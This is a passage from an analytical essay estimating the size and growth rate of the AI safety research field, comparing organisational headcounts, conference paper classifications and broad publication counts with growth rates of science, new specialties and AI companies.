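Comparing the organisations in McAleese's two tables removes some of the doubt about growth from 2022 to 2025. The 2022 table has 197 FTEs at 21 named organisations, excluding 80 people under "Other", a category with no equivalent in the 2025 table. By 2025 those same organisations had about 223 FTEs. Some had grown a lot, such as Anthropic, from 15 to 40, but others had shrunk or closed. Nearly all the growth in the total came from organisations that were new to the list.

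The newly listed organisations had about 380 FTEs in 2025. Roughly 240 of these were at organisations that started in 2023 or later, which is clearly growth. The other 143 were at organisations that already existed in 2022 but were not in that year's technical table. These include the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20 FTEs), which dates from 2018, and Sharon Li's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (10 FTEs), which dates from 2020.

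How fast the named organisations grew depends on how many of those 143 people were already there in 2022:

- If none of them were, the total went from 197 to 604, or 45% a year.
- If half of them were, it went from about 269 to 604, or 31% a year.
- If all of them were, it went from 340 to 604, or 21% a year.

The middle case seems the most accurate, since most of these groups were young in 2022 and had probably not reached their current size. The guesses for individual organisations are still rough. For example, the table shows the Center for Human-Compatible AI falling from 25 FTEs to 10, but a researcher there estimated that it had 18 in 2025.

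The data also leave out some closed organisations, because someone who searches the web for AI safety organisations in 2025 will mostly find those that still exist. McAleese's table includes only three technical groups that had closed: MIRI's research programme, the Future of Humanity Institute and Sam Bowman's group at New York University, all of which ended in 2024. Encultured AI, which had two people in the 2022 table, is missing from the new one. Leaving out closed organisations makes the past workforce look smaller and growth look faster, whereas the constant-staff assumption makes growth look slower. If the 2022 workforce was 10% larger than counted because of organisations that have since disappeared, the constant-staff growth rate for 2022 to 2025 would be 12% instead of 16%. It is hard to know whether 10% is realistic, though the field is small enough that people would probably remember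 a large group that had closed.

One reader inferred from McAleese's upward revisions of past figures that the true number is 50% to 100% above the current count. The 143 FTEs also help test this inference, because they belong to organisations that McAleese missed the first time, so the change of model does not affect them. If these organisations had half to all of their present staff in 2022, adding those staff would raise the first count by 26% to 52%. The true gap was probably smaller, because some of those people were already in the "Other" row. An undercount of 50% is possible on this evidence, but 100% looks too high for organisations of the kind McAleese lists.

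Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate of safety staffing at the leading AI companies. According to a summary of the column, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the total was about 373 full-time people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. McAleese counts 85 at the first three and does not list xAI. Replacing 85 with 373 would raise the technical total from 604 to 892, an increase of 48%. However, we don't know what Olson counted as safety work, and the 200 at OpenAI may well include people who work on the safety of current products. It would be a mistake to read the two numbers as a trend, because that would mean the companies' safety teams had more than quadrupled in six months.

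An undercount distorts the growth rate only if the share of people missed changes, and McAleese probably missed a smaller share in 2025 than in 2022. If the 2022 count should have been 50% higher and the 2025 count 25% higher, the field grew from 416 people to 755, or 22% a year. This problem affects any comparison of an old count with a new one, because the new count benefits from several more years of finding people. But if academic safety research has grown faster than the listed organisations, as McAleese suspects, the counts understate the growth rate of the whole field.

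### The range of doubling times

Another estimate of the growth rate comes from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers. Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that "deployed research talent" was increasing 1.25-fold a year, which means doubling every 3.1 years. Applications to mentor MATS participants were growing 1.5-fold, and applications to take part were growing faster. Kidd is well placed to know, but did not explain the 1.25 figure, which may also be partly based on McAleese's analysis. That analysis appeared two months earlier and used data that Kidd had supplied.

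The headcounts support a doubling time for technical staff of between two and four and a half years, or growth of about 17% to 41% a year. Three years is the best single estimate. It is close to the figures from chaining Todd's counts to McAleese's, from McAleese's two counts alone, and from the middle case for the named organisations, though these all share some data. A doubling time below two years requires either mixing a narrow early count with a broad late one or assuming that almost everyone missing from McAleese's 2022 count joined the field later. A doubling time above four and a half years requires the field to have had nearly 400 technical researchers in 2022, more than any count made at the time except the estimate that 80,000 Hours adapted to include academics.

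## How much do the count and the growth rate change with the definition?

Technical staff at AI safety organisations have doubled about every three years, but conference papers on the safety of highly capable AI have doubled about every year. A much broader literature, which includes a lot of work on making ordinary AI systems reliable, doubled about every two and a half years up to 2023. These rates differ partly because the sources define safety differently and partly because some count papers instead of people.

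### Staff of dedicated organisations

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* bases its headcounts on a list of organisations that focus on, or contribute significantly to, the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. McAleese told a reader that the technical organisations work on misuse as well as the risk of AI systems turning against their makers, and that most of their staff do experimental research on topics such as robustness and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

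It is still hard to decide which organisations to count. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a contractor's mapping of the whole field for MATS over several weeks, found one group that documents mental health crises linked to chatbots and another that offers Buddhist insights to AI developers. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, puts an estimated 10% to 25% of its money and effort into AI risk and the rest into other global problems. One funder held senior positions at four of the organisations, so adding up their team pages would count that person four times.

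The contractor also looked at Safe Superintelligence, a company with an estimated 50 employees that is missing from McAleese's table. Adding all 50 would raise the technical total of 604 by 8%, though nobody outside the company knows how many of them work on safety. The company appeared to have published only a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants, so a count based on papers would leave it out.

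### Papers on the safety of advanced AI

A count of papers doesn't depend on what an author's employer calls itself. A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model from China, sorted each paper into one of four classes using its title and abstract: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class is for work on misalignment and on *frontier* models, the most capable of their time.

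| Year | Papers on safety | Safety's share | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

From 2019 to 2025 the number of safety papers grew 109% a year, doubling every 11 months. The 2019 count of nine papers is an unreliable starting point, but starting from the 26 papers of 2020 gives a similar result of 96% a year, with a doubling time of just over 12 months. The 2026 count already exceeds the 2025 total. If NeurIPS accepts about as many papers as it did in 2025 and 8.3% of them are on safety, the 2026 total will be about 1,440, nearly double that of 2025.

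The number of safety papers rose 36% a year from 2020 to 2022, which is within the range that the headcounts support. It then doubled in 2023 and rose 3.7-fold in 2024, when the conferences would have been accepting work begun after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The growth of the conferences themselves accounts for about a third of the increase from 2019 to 2025, measured on a log scale. Safety's share of accepted papers doubled every 1.4 years.

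In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro found a similar growth rate in a larger set of 69,290 papers. The papers came from the same three conferences, a fourth on AI in general, three on language processing and three on ethics. The number of safety papers grew by 107% a year, from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and their share of all papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%.

This agreement is limited evidence that the labels are right, because both projects used DeepSeek models, almost identical classes and many of the same papers, so they could easily share the same mistakes. Silva and Oduro did test their labels with Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models' labels matched for 98% of papers on whether the paper belonged to either safety or ethics.

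The two models agreed less about whether safety was a main aim of a paper or a side note. Silva and Oduro used this test in a second stage, which cut 3,172 candidate safety papers to 2,182. The models gave the same answer 85% of the time, but since most papers pass the test, they would often have agreed by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was only 0.46. One author then judged the 34 papers in the sample on which the models disagreed, and sided with the original model on 29.

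Applying the side-note test makes the growth rate much higher. Silva and Oduro report that the share of papers passing it was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the share of candidates in every year. They conclude that the upward trend does not depend on how strict the test is, but this is true only of its direction, not its speed. With a constant gap of 1.5 points, the candidates would have risen from 2.0% of papers in 2020 to 7.9% in 2025, or from about 140 papers to about 1,600. They would have doubled every 1.4 years, while the papers that passed doubled every year. The difference arises because the test would have removed three quarters of the candidates in 2020 but only a fifth in 2025.

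### Adding ethics, robustness and explanation

Including ethics papers lowers the growth rate further. At the same ten conferences, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, doubling every 2.6 years. Safety and ethics papers together rose from 352 to 2,495, doubling every 1.8 years.

Roytburg and Miller also separate safety from ethics, but they include much more under safety. They classed 2,874 papers from 2020 to 2025 as purely about safety, only about a third more than Silva and Oduro's 2,182, but the two sets are very different. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers in their own data, where they had classed only 27% as safety. They had classed another 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning, often because the papers used a word such as "conservative" in a technical sense unrelated to the dangers of AI. The totals are close partly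 because Roytburg and Miller did not yet have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, and 2025 was by far the biggest year for safety.

The number of safety authors depends even more on the definition. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 9,634 people had written only on safety, but just 1,233 of them had more than one paper.

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) made an early attempt at a broad count in *AI safety*. They searched three academic databases for work from 1985 to 2019 on eleven topics, including ethics, policy, fairness, privacy and explanation. They adjusted the search terms until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. They found that research had increased significantly since 2015, with interpretability and explanation contributing the most.

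The three-conference classification found nine papers in 2019, but under this definition the field already had thousands by then. More than a thousand of them had "decision trees" as a keyword and 929 had "fuzzy systems". Both are older techniques that have little to do with the systems worrying the people in McAleese's table. A decision tree can make it easier to see why a bank's software refused a loan. It's reasonable to call that safety, but it's a different field from the one that had about a dozen researchers at its four main employers in 2016.

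The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research trends. ETO trained a machine learning model to find safety articles in a database of hundreds of millions of publications, using a definition meant to capture "everything in the ballpark". According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, there were about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, and output grew 312% over the period. A rise of 312% is a 4.12-fold increase, so over five years

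g = 4.12^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 33%

and the doubling time is 2.4 years. ETO warns that its model sometimes picks out articles that are not about safety. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, found 315% growth from 2017 to 2022, which is almost exactly the same rate.

Safety is about 2% of all AI research in both editions. So safety, broadly defined, grew about as fast as AI research as a whole, but the share of conference papers on safety in the narrow sense rose more than tenfold from 2020 to 2025.

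ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) changes the period covered to 2019–2024. The new country tables list 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO also says that nearly 200,000 medical AI articles make up roughly 10% of AI research, so safety's share would now be just under 3%.

Growth varied enormously between countries:

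| Authors' country | Safety articles, 2019 to 2024 | Growth over the period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 6.8 years |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 2.3 years |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 4.0 years |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4.4 years |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 1.3 years |

The broad literature is evidently a poor proxy for the people in the headcounts. American output grew 11% a year, about half McAleese's lowest growth figure for technical staff, although many of the best-known safety organisations are American. India's output grew 74% a year, yet no Indian group appears in McAleese's technical table.

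### Why papers grew faster than staff

From 2022 to 2025, safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744, a 15.5-fold increase, while McAleese's technical headcount rose 2.2-fold. If the people in that headcount had written all the papers, their average output would have risen sevenfold in three years.

For most of the safety papers, a search found no link to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The team behind the three-conference classification searched the papers' full text for these names among the authors' employers and in the acknowledgements. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a link. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. The number of linked papers therefore doubled every 17 months, while the number of unlinked papers rose from 4 to 804, doubling every 11 months. The search probably missed about 10% of the links,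 which is far too few to change this result.

The unlinked papers support an academic's claim to McAleese that much safety research happens outside organisations with that label. Roytburg and Miller's data have 3.2 different authors for every paper, and at that ratio 804 papers would involve about 2,600 people. If each of them spent a fifth of the year on the work, they would add about 500 FTEs to a technical total of roughly 600. The field could then be nearly twice as large as the headcount, even if the headcount includes every safety organisation. However, the one-fifth is a guess, and some of these authors will never write about safety again.

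Even the linked papers grew faster than the staff, partly because an organisation can be linked to a paper it did not lead. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of the safety papers but led only 42, and a funder can support a whole university group without hiring anyone. Publishing habits may also have changed. Juric and colleagues noted that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons, and that many interesting ideas in the field appeared only on blogs. If safety researchers now send more of their work to conferences, the number of papers rises even without more researchers.

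People sometimes blame larger teams, but that explanation needs care. The number of papers equals

people × papers per person ÷ authors per paper

so larger teams alone would make papers grow more slowly than people. They help to explain the gap only if each researcher also joins more papers, and by a larger factor. Roytburg and Miller give a single ratio for the whole period, which can't settle whether that happened.

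Some of the growth is relabelling. Researchers who used to describe a method as making models more reliable may now describe it as making them safer, because safety attracts attention and money. Critics call this *safetywashing* when the work improves AI in general but does little for safety. Silva and Oduro class general reliability research separately to keep it out of their safety count, and the side-note test should remove papers that mention safety only in passing.

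However, their rules also cause some relabelling. Research on adversarial robustness counts as reliability if it concerns a narrow image-recognition model, but as safety if it concerns a large language model. A researcher who spent 2020 finding images that fool a classifier and 2025 finding prompts that fool a chatbot would enter the safety count without changing speciality. Many researchers must have made that kind of move, since ETO reports that the number of articles on large language models grew 886% from 2019 to 2024.

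The mix of topics fits this explanation. Papers about attacking, testing or constraining models went from about six of the 34 safety papers in *Whose Safety?* in 2020 to about 770 by 2025. Interpretability also grew quickly, from about 19 papers to a little over 400. But *agent foundations*, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act, is one of the oldest parts of the field and depends little on language models. It grew only from six papers to about eight.

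### The dispute over the boundary

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for a broad definition of AI safety. They say that tying the field to existential risk shuts out researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and gives people who doubt the existential risks a reason to resist safety measures in general. They also see AI safety as a continuation of older safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine.

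Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, selected from nearly 2,800 search results up to November 2023. To qualify, a paper had to give the need for safe AI as part of its motivation and offer something useful beyond one narrow application. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example how to train a classifier when some training examples are mislabeled. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their focus on peer-reviewed work leaves out much of what AI companies and online forums produce. Their review therefore shows that a lot of careful work on present-day problems is described as safety research, but not what share of the field that work makes up.

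The case for a narrow definition depends on what the count is for. 80,000 Hours wants to know where an extra person would help most. It points out that companies already have a commercial reason to do some kinds of safety work, because a model that understands and follows instructions is a better product. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* adds that existing incentives do not necessarily favour work on the most serious risks. Counting everyone who makes AI more reliable would hide a shortage of people working on those risks. I think this is a good argument for keeping a narrow count, but not for reserving the word "safety" for the work it covers.

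McAleese and 80,000 Hours both define the field narrowly, but McAleese selects people by their employer and 80,000 Hours by the severity of the risk they work on. This is one reason the 80,000 Hours total is much larger.

Another approach would be to weight people by the value of their work. In a discussion of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, one commenter guessed that researchers connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, did about 70% of the valuable work on AI safety. The other side stressed that universities have far more senior people who can train newcomers, but the commenter doubted that those people had much useful to say about safety. A weighted count would be more informative than a plain one if people agreed on the weights, but they disagree about whose work is valuable.

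Silva and Oduro use a narrow definition of safety in order to criticise it. The definition comes from AI companies' safety policies, most of which require action when a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or could escape human control, but not when it discriminates. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities. Silva and Oduro accept that their definitions partly guarantee this result, because they put most research on social bias in the ethics class. They therefore also checked the wording of the abstracts separately from the classes.

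Their best example is a group of papers which found that two safety methods, toxicity filters and alignment training, can harm speakers of African American English. All of these papers count as ethics. But if studying how to train a model to be harmless is safety research, studying whom that training harms seems to be safety research too. Counting such papers as safety would hardly affect the growth rate, because there are so few of them, but it would make the definition more consistent.

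The narrow paper counts also contain little work on the catastrophes that motivate the definition. Of Silva and Oduro's safety papers, 28 (1.3%) are mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or *control*, which means keeping a system from doing damage even if it is misaligned. The three-conference classification has 101 papers (4.3%) on the same four topics. Its inclusion of 2026 may explain some of the difference, but the difference also suggests that the labels are unreliable for small topics. Both figures are low partly because much of this work appears in company reports and blog posts. The three conferences accepted nine papers on control in eight years, while McAleese's table lists 10 FTEs working on control at Redwood Research alone.

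The more serious problem with using a definition based on frontier models to measure growth is that there were few highly capable language models to study in 2020 and a great many by 2025. Part of the annual doubling therefore reflects the arrival of those models. The headcounts, though rough, better measure how many people have made safety their job, while the paper counts better show how quickly the topic has spread among other AI researchers.

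| What counts | Source | Count | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at safety organisations | McAleese | 277 FTEs in 2022, 604 in 2025 | About 3 years |
| Frontier safety papers linked to a safety organisation or funder, three conferences | 2026 classification | 5 in 2019, 150 in part of 2026 | 1.4 years |
| All frontier safety papers, three conferences | 2026 classification | 9 in 2019, 744 in 2025 | 0.9 years |
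| Frontier safety papers, ten conferences | *Whose Safety?* | 34 in 2020, 1,282 in 2025 | 1.0 years |
| The same, including papers with safety as a side note | Calculated from *Whose Safety?* | About 140 in 2020, about 1,600 in 2025 | 1.4 years |
| Safety and ethics papers, ten conferences | *Whose Safety?* | 352 in 2020, 2,495 in 2025 | 1.8 years |
| Safety articles in the broadest sense, worldwide | ETO | About 45,000 in total, 2018 to 2023 | 2.4 years |

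The rows cover different years, which exaggerates the contrast between the narrow and broad paper counts. ETO's worldwide growth figure stops in 2023, just before the steepest rise. From 2020 to 2023, Silva and Oduro's narrow count grew from 34 papers to 160, doubling every 1.3 years.

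## How fast do science as a whole, new specialties and AI research usually grow?

The world's scientific literature has doubled about every 14 years since the 1950s, while the number of papers at the three leading machine learning conferences has doubled every 2.8 years since 2019. The technical AI safety workforce doubles in about three years, so it is growing several times faster than science as a whole, but probably no faster than AI research.

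### Science as a whole

The best-known claim about the growth of science, from Price's *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), is that it "tends to double within a period of 10 to 15 years" when measured by the number of journals. Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, adds that Price traced this pattern back to the early eighteenth century, so it predates the boom after the Second World War.

Science grew more slowly by stricter measures. In his earlier book *Science Since Babylon* (1961), Price put the doubling time at about 15 years for scientists in general (4.7% growth a year), 20 years for measures of higher-quality science (3.5%) and 10 years for measures of lower-quality science (7.2%). The doubling times come from a US National Science Foundation summary of the book, which Sinick and a co-author quote in a MIRI blog post on the size of the AI field.

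Price also concluded that 80% to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were still alive. With a doubling time of 15 years, seven eighths of all scientists in history started work in the last 45 years, and most of them are still alive. In *Big Science*, Wang and Barabási (2021) report the same share for today and a literature that doubles every 12 years. At AI safety's doubling time of three years, seven eighths of everyone who ever joined the field would have joined in the last nine years.

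Price thought that the growth of science had to slow before scientists outnumbered everyone else, and by 1961 he worried that it had already slowed. Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, write that scholars at the time widely accepted his forecast, but that the slowdown did not happen.

Bornmann and colleagues tested the forecast on publication counts from four databases, one of which goes back to the seventeenth century. They let the growth rate change between periods and estimated the dates of those changes from the data.

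| Period | Annual growth in publications | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675 to 1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815 to 1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881 to 1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952 to 2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |
| One rate for the whole period | 4.10% | 17.3 years |

They rejected the S-curve because an exponential curve fitted better. It did for all publications together, but in the physical and technical sciences the S-curve fitted slightly better than a single exponential. Both fitted far worse than a series of exponentials with different rates. This is good evidence against one S-curve covering the whole history of science, but weaker evidence that no ceiling exists.

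Their counts are also cumulative, so each year's total includes every earlier paper, which makes a recent slowdown hard to see. If yearly output grew 5% a year for a long time and then stopped growing, the cumulative total would still rise by 4.8% the next year and by 3.2% ten years later.

Other measures give quite different rates. An earlier study by Bornmann and colleagues counted the works that later papers cited and found three phases of growth. The rate started below 1% a year and tripled from each phase to the next, so the latest rate could be as high as 9%. But the number of publications in the Web of Science database grew only 2.96% a year from 1980 to 2012.

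The number of papers could grow because there are more researchers or because each researcher publishes more. Bornmann and colleagues favour the first explanation, citing a study of more than 40,000 scientists by Fanelli and Larivière. It found that the average scientist's output, adjusted for co-authorship, had not risen and had mostly fallen. The number of researchers has grown more slowly than the literature, at least in richer countries. In the OECD, it grew 3.3% a year from 1995 to 2005, which means doubling every 21 years. In China it grew 10.8% a year. Both rates are well below the 17% to 41% a year that the headcounts support for technical AI safety.

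### New specialties

Science as a whole is an easy baseline to beat, because its growth rate averages young fields with old and shrinking ones. New specialties are a fairer comparison. One way to study their growth is to treat ideas as infections, as Goffman and Newill proposed in the 1960s. In their model, described in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012), a scientist who has caught an idea publishes a paper on it, and other scientists catch the idea from the paper.

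Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, fitted a model of this kind to six specialties. It divides researchers into four groups:

- *Susceptible* (S): people who might take up the topic.
- *Exposed* (E): people who have met the idea but have not published on it, such as doctoral students in training.
- *Infected* (I): people who publish on the topic and can pass it on.
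- *Recovered* (R): people who have stopped publishing on it.

N is the total of all four. Without an extra term for repeated contacts, which mattered little in most of the fields, the equations are

dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE

dI/dt = κE − γI

dR/dt = γI

Each equation gives the yearly change in one group. New people enter the susceptible pool at rate Λ. Contact with active authors moves them into the exposed group at a rate set by β. Exposed people start publishing after an average of 1/κ years and stay active for an average of 1/γ years. R₀, which equals β/γ, is the average number of people an active author brings in while nearly everyone is still susceptible. For some fields, Bettencourt and colleagues replaced ΛN with a fixed number of recruits a year.

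They didn't report early growth rates for the number of authors, but the fitted values imply them. While almost everyone is susceptible, the infected group grows exponentially at a rate r that satisfies

(r + κ)(r + γ) = κβ

For quantum computing, κ is 0.41, γ is 1.18 and β is 3.78, so r is about 0.51, which means growth of 66% a year (e^0.51 ≈ 1.66).

| Field | Time to first paper (1/κ) | Time active (1/γ) | R₀ | Implied early growth | Doubling time |
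|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | 2.4 years | 0.8 years | 3.2 | 66% | 1.4 years |
| Carbon nanotubes | 2.0 years | 10 years | 9.7 | 54% | 1.6 years |
| H5N1 bird flu | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 2.4 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| Cosmic strings | 4.0 years | 0.6 years | 2.6 | 35% | 2.3 years |
| Prions and scrapie | 4.5 years | 2.7 years | 1.9 | 11% | 6.8 years |
| Cosmological inflation | 5.0 years | 4.8 years | 64 | Roughly linear | – |

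Four of the six specialties initially doubled faster than the AI safety workforce has. The rate for prions applies only to the first few authors, because repeated contacts mattered more in that field and would soon have sped up its growth. Inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely quickly, had by far the highest R₀, but its total number of authors rose by a roughly constant amount each year for more than two decades, so a high R₀ evidently does not guarantee rapid exponential growth.

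These rates count authors, including people who wrote one paper and left, so the closest comparison is with safety papers rather than full-time staff. The number of conference papers on the safety of advanced AI has doubled about every year, faster than any of the six, but this is partly because the conferences grew rapidly.

The quantum computing figures need particular caution because the 66% annual growth rate describes, at best, only the field's take-off. At that rate, a single author in 1970 would have become more authors by 1989 than the 11,627 in the entire susceptible pool at the start of the fit. The field grew very slowly for more than twenty years and took off in the mid-1990s, after Peter Shor and Lov Grover published algorithms that showed what a quantum computer could do better than an ordinary one. Bettencourt and colleagues accounted for the delay by letting the susceptible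 pool grow only from 1990.

The paper is also inconsistent about how fast the pool grew. The text puts recruitment at 40% to 50% a year for quantum computing and carbon nanotubes, but the results table gives Λ as 1.03 for quantum computing and 0.04 for carbon nanotubes. A value of 1.03 would nearly triple the pool every year, while 0.04 would grow it by only about 4%. Neither value is a usable baseline for how fast a field recruits.

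A close fit is weak evidence for the model because it has nine adjustable numbers (five rates and four starting values) and the data are cumulative author counts, which form smooth curves that can only rise. Bettencourt and colleagues acknowledge that a model with several stages of training, or with contact rates that change over time, might also fit quantum computing. They also say better data would be needed to tell whether a field grew by recruiting newcomers or by converting researchers already working in related fields. This distinction matters a great deal for AI safety because a machine learning researcher can switch topics in months, whereas a new doctoral student takes years to train.

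The six fields also don't show what usually happens to a new specialty. Each had a discovery, a breakthrough or a surge of interest, and a sample chosen that way leaves out ideas that attracted a dozen people and were then abandoned. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2022) notes that most research on the subject consists of case studies, and that fields vary widely in size and in how quickly they rise and fall. The model's forecasts are uncertain too. Its prediction that quantum computing would start to saturate within five to ten years depends on an estimate of how many people might ever join the field, a number nobody can observe directly.

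A more robust finding is that, in all six fields, the number of new papers in a year was roughly proportional to the number of new authors raised to some power α. If α is 1, doubling the new authors doubles the new papers. The highest α was 1.37, for quantum computing after its take-off, so doubling the new authors multiplied the new papers by about 2.6. The lowest was 0.78, for prion research.

The number of AI safety papers rose 15.5-fold from 2022 to 2025. Even with α at 1.37, that would imply 7.4 times as many new authors a year, while the staff of safety organisations only about doubled.

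### AI research

AI research has not followed a simple S-curve. According to Sinick and a co-author, the number of AI publications at least doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995 (about 15% a year or more), then grew only about 50% every five years from 1995 to 2010 (8% a year). Anyone fitting an S-curve in 2010 could reasonably have concluded that the field was approaching its ceiling.

Growth then picked up sharply. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025, an increase of 29% a year. For NeurIPS alone, Paper Copilot's *NIPS Statistics* lists 90 papers in 1987, its first year, and NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 5,290 for 2025. That is an increase of 11% a year, about half the conference's rate since 2020. Easier acceptance does not explain the recent rise, since NeurIPS accepted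 24.5% of its 21,575 submissions in 2025, about the same share as in earlier years.

The latest figures are higher still. ICLR and ICML accepted 11,979 papers in 2026, up 72% from about 6,960 in 2025. Even if NeurIPS accepts no more papers than it did in 2025, the three conferences will have about 17,270 papers in 2026, 41% more than the year before. Some of this growth may come from researchers using AI to write papers faster, in which case the number of researchers has grown more slowly than the number of papers.

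The number of AI researchers is harder to estimate. Sinick and the co-author found 260,000 AI authors in Microsoft's academic database, but the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society, a professional body for part of the field, had only about 7,000 members. The two concluded that they could not meaningfully estimate how fast the number of AI researchers had grown. Counting papers does not solve the problem, because collaboration has changed too. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 106,622 papers from 2000 to 2024 and found increasingly complex collaboration networks.

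Job advertisements suggest that demand for AI developers has risen quickly. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026) counts advertisements for jobs that involve designing, training or deploying AI systems, but not for jobs that only involve using them. About 1.6 million such advertisements have appeared in the United States since 2010, and about a fifth of them (331,445) appeared in 2025.

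### Staff at AI companies

The leading AI companies have grown much faster than the research literature. In 2023, Anthropic went from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770 (Pasricha, *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*). OpenAI had about 4,500 by March 2026 and planned to reach roughly 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026). Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) puts Anthropic at roughly 5,000 in June 2026. These figures imply that from late 2023 OpenAI's staff slightly more than doubled each year and Anthropic's tripled.

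*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that staff numbers grew 2.0-fold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind. Its figure of 7,400 OpenAI employees in 2025 is almost certainly too high, since 4,500 were reported the following spring. That figure came from market research firms, whose numbers often exceed those in the press. The same analysis gives 1.7-fold for OpenAI and 3-fold for Anthropic when it uses lower counts from the research organisation Epoch AI. Part of DeepMind's growth probably came from its merger with Google Brain.

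Such growth cannot last because, as Price argued about scientists, it would eventually require more people than exist. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* projects that OpenAI would employ 32 billion people in 2047 if the trends continued.

### Has safety gained on AI research?

A reader of McAleese's 2025 analysis argued that safety was falling behind because research on making AI more capable was growing 30% to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's figure of 21% for technical safety staff. The reader inferred the higher rate from the fact that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and the number of machine learning papers had roughly doubled every two years.

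That estimate for AI research holds up fairly well, but 21% is the wrong figure to set against it. It covers growth since 2010 and assumes that no safety organisation ever changed size. Comparing the same three years gives a much smaller gap:

| | 2022 | 2025 | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at the three conferences | 4,998 | 12,249 | 35% |
| Technical safety staff (McAleese) | 277 | 604 | 30% |
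| Safety staff per 100 conference papers | 5.5 | 4.9 | −4% |

The difference is well within the error of the 2022 headcount. Over a longer period the two rates are almost identical. Conference papers grew 29% a year from 2019 to 2025, and safety staff grew 28% a year from 2017 to 2025 when Todd's early counts are joined to McAleese's. The number of dedicated safety staff has therefore grown about as fast as AI research, or slightly slower.

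Safety staff have probably become a smaller share of the companies' total staff, though not everywhere. DeepMind's safety teams grew 39% in 2023 and 37% by mid-2024, about as fast as the company as a whole. McAleese's counts for Anthropic also imply that its safety staff grew 39% a year, but the company's total staff at least doubled each year. However, total staff includes many people who do not build AI, and it can grow much faster than research teams when a company starts selling a popular product and needs salespeople, lawyers and customer support. Epoch AI's *AI Companies* points out that OpenAI's total includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff.

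The share of conference papers on AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 6.1% in 2025, mostly because AI researchers outside the safety organisations took up the topic.

Safety's share of the AI workforce is far smaller than its share of papers. CSET estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development in March 2026. McAleese counts 604 technical safety staff worldwide, which is about 0.1% of that number. The share would be lower if AI developers in other countries were included, and only 0.2% if McAleese had missed half of the safety researchers. The share is higher at the leading companies. Olson's rough count is 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 2% of the roughly 16,000 people at the first three, and the share would be somewhat lower with xAI's employees included.

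## How fast did molecular biology grow?

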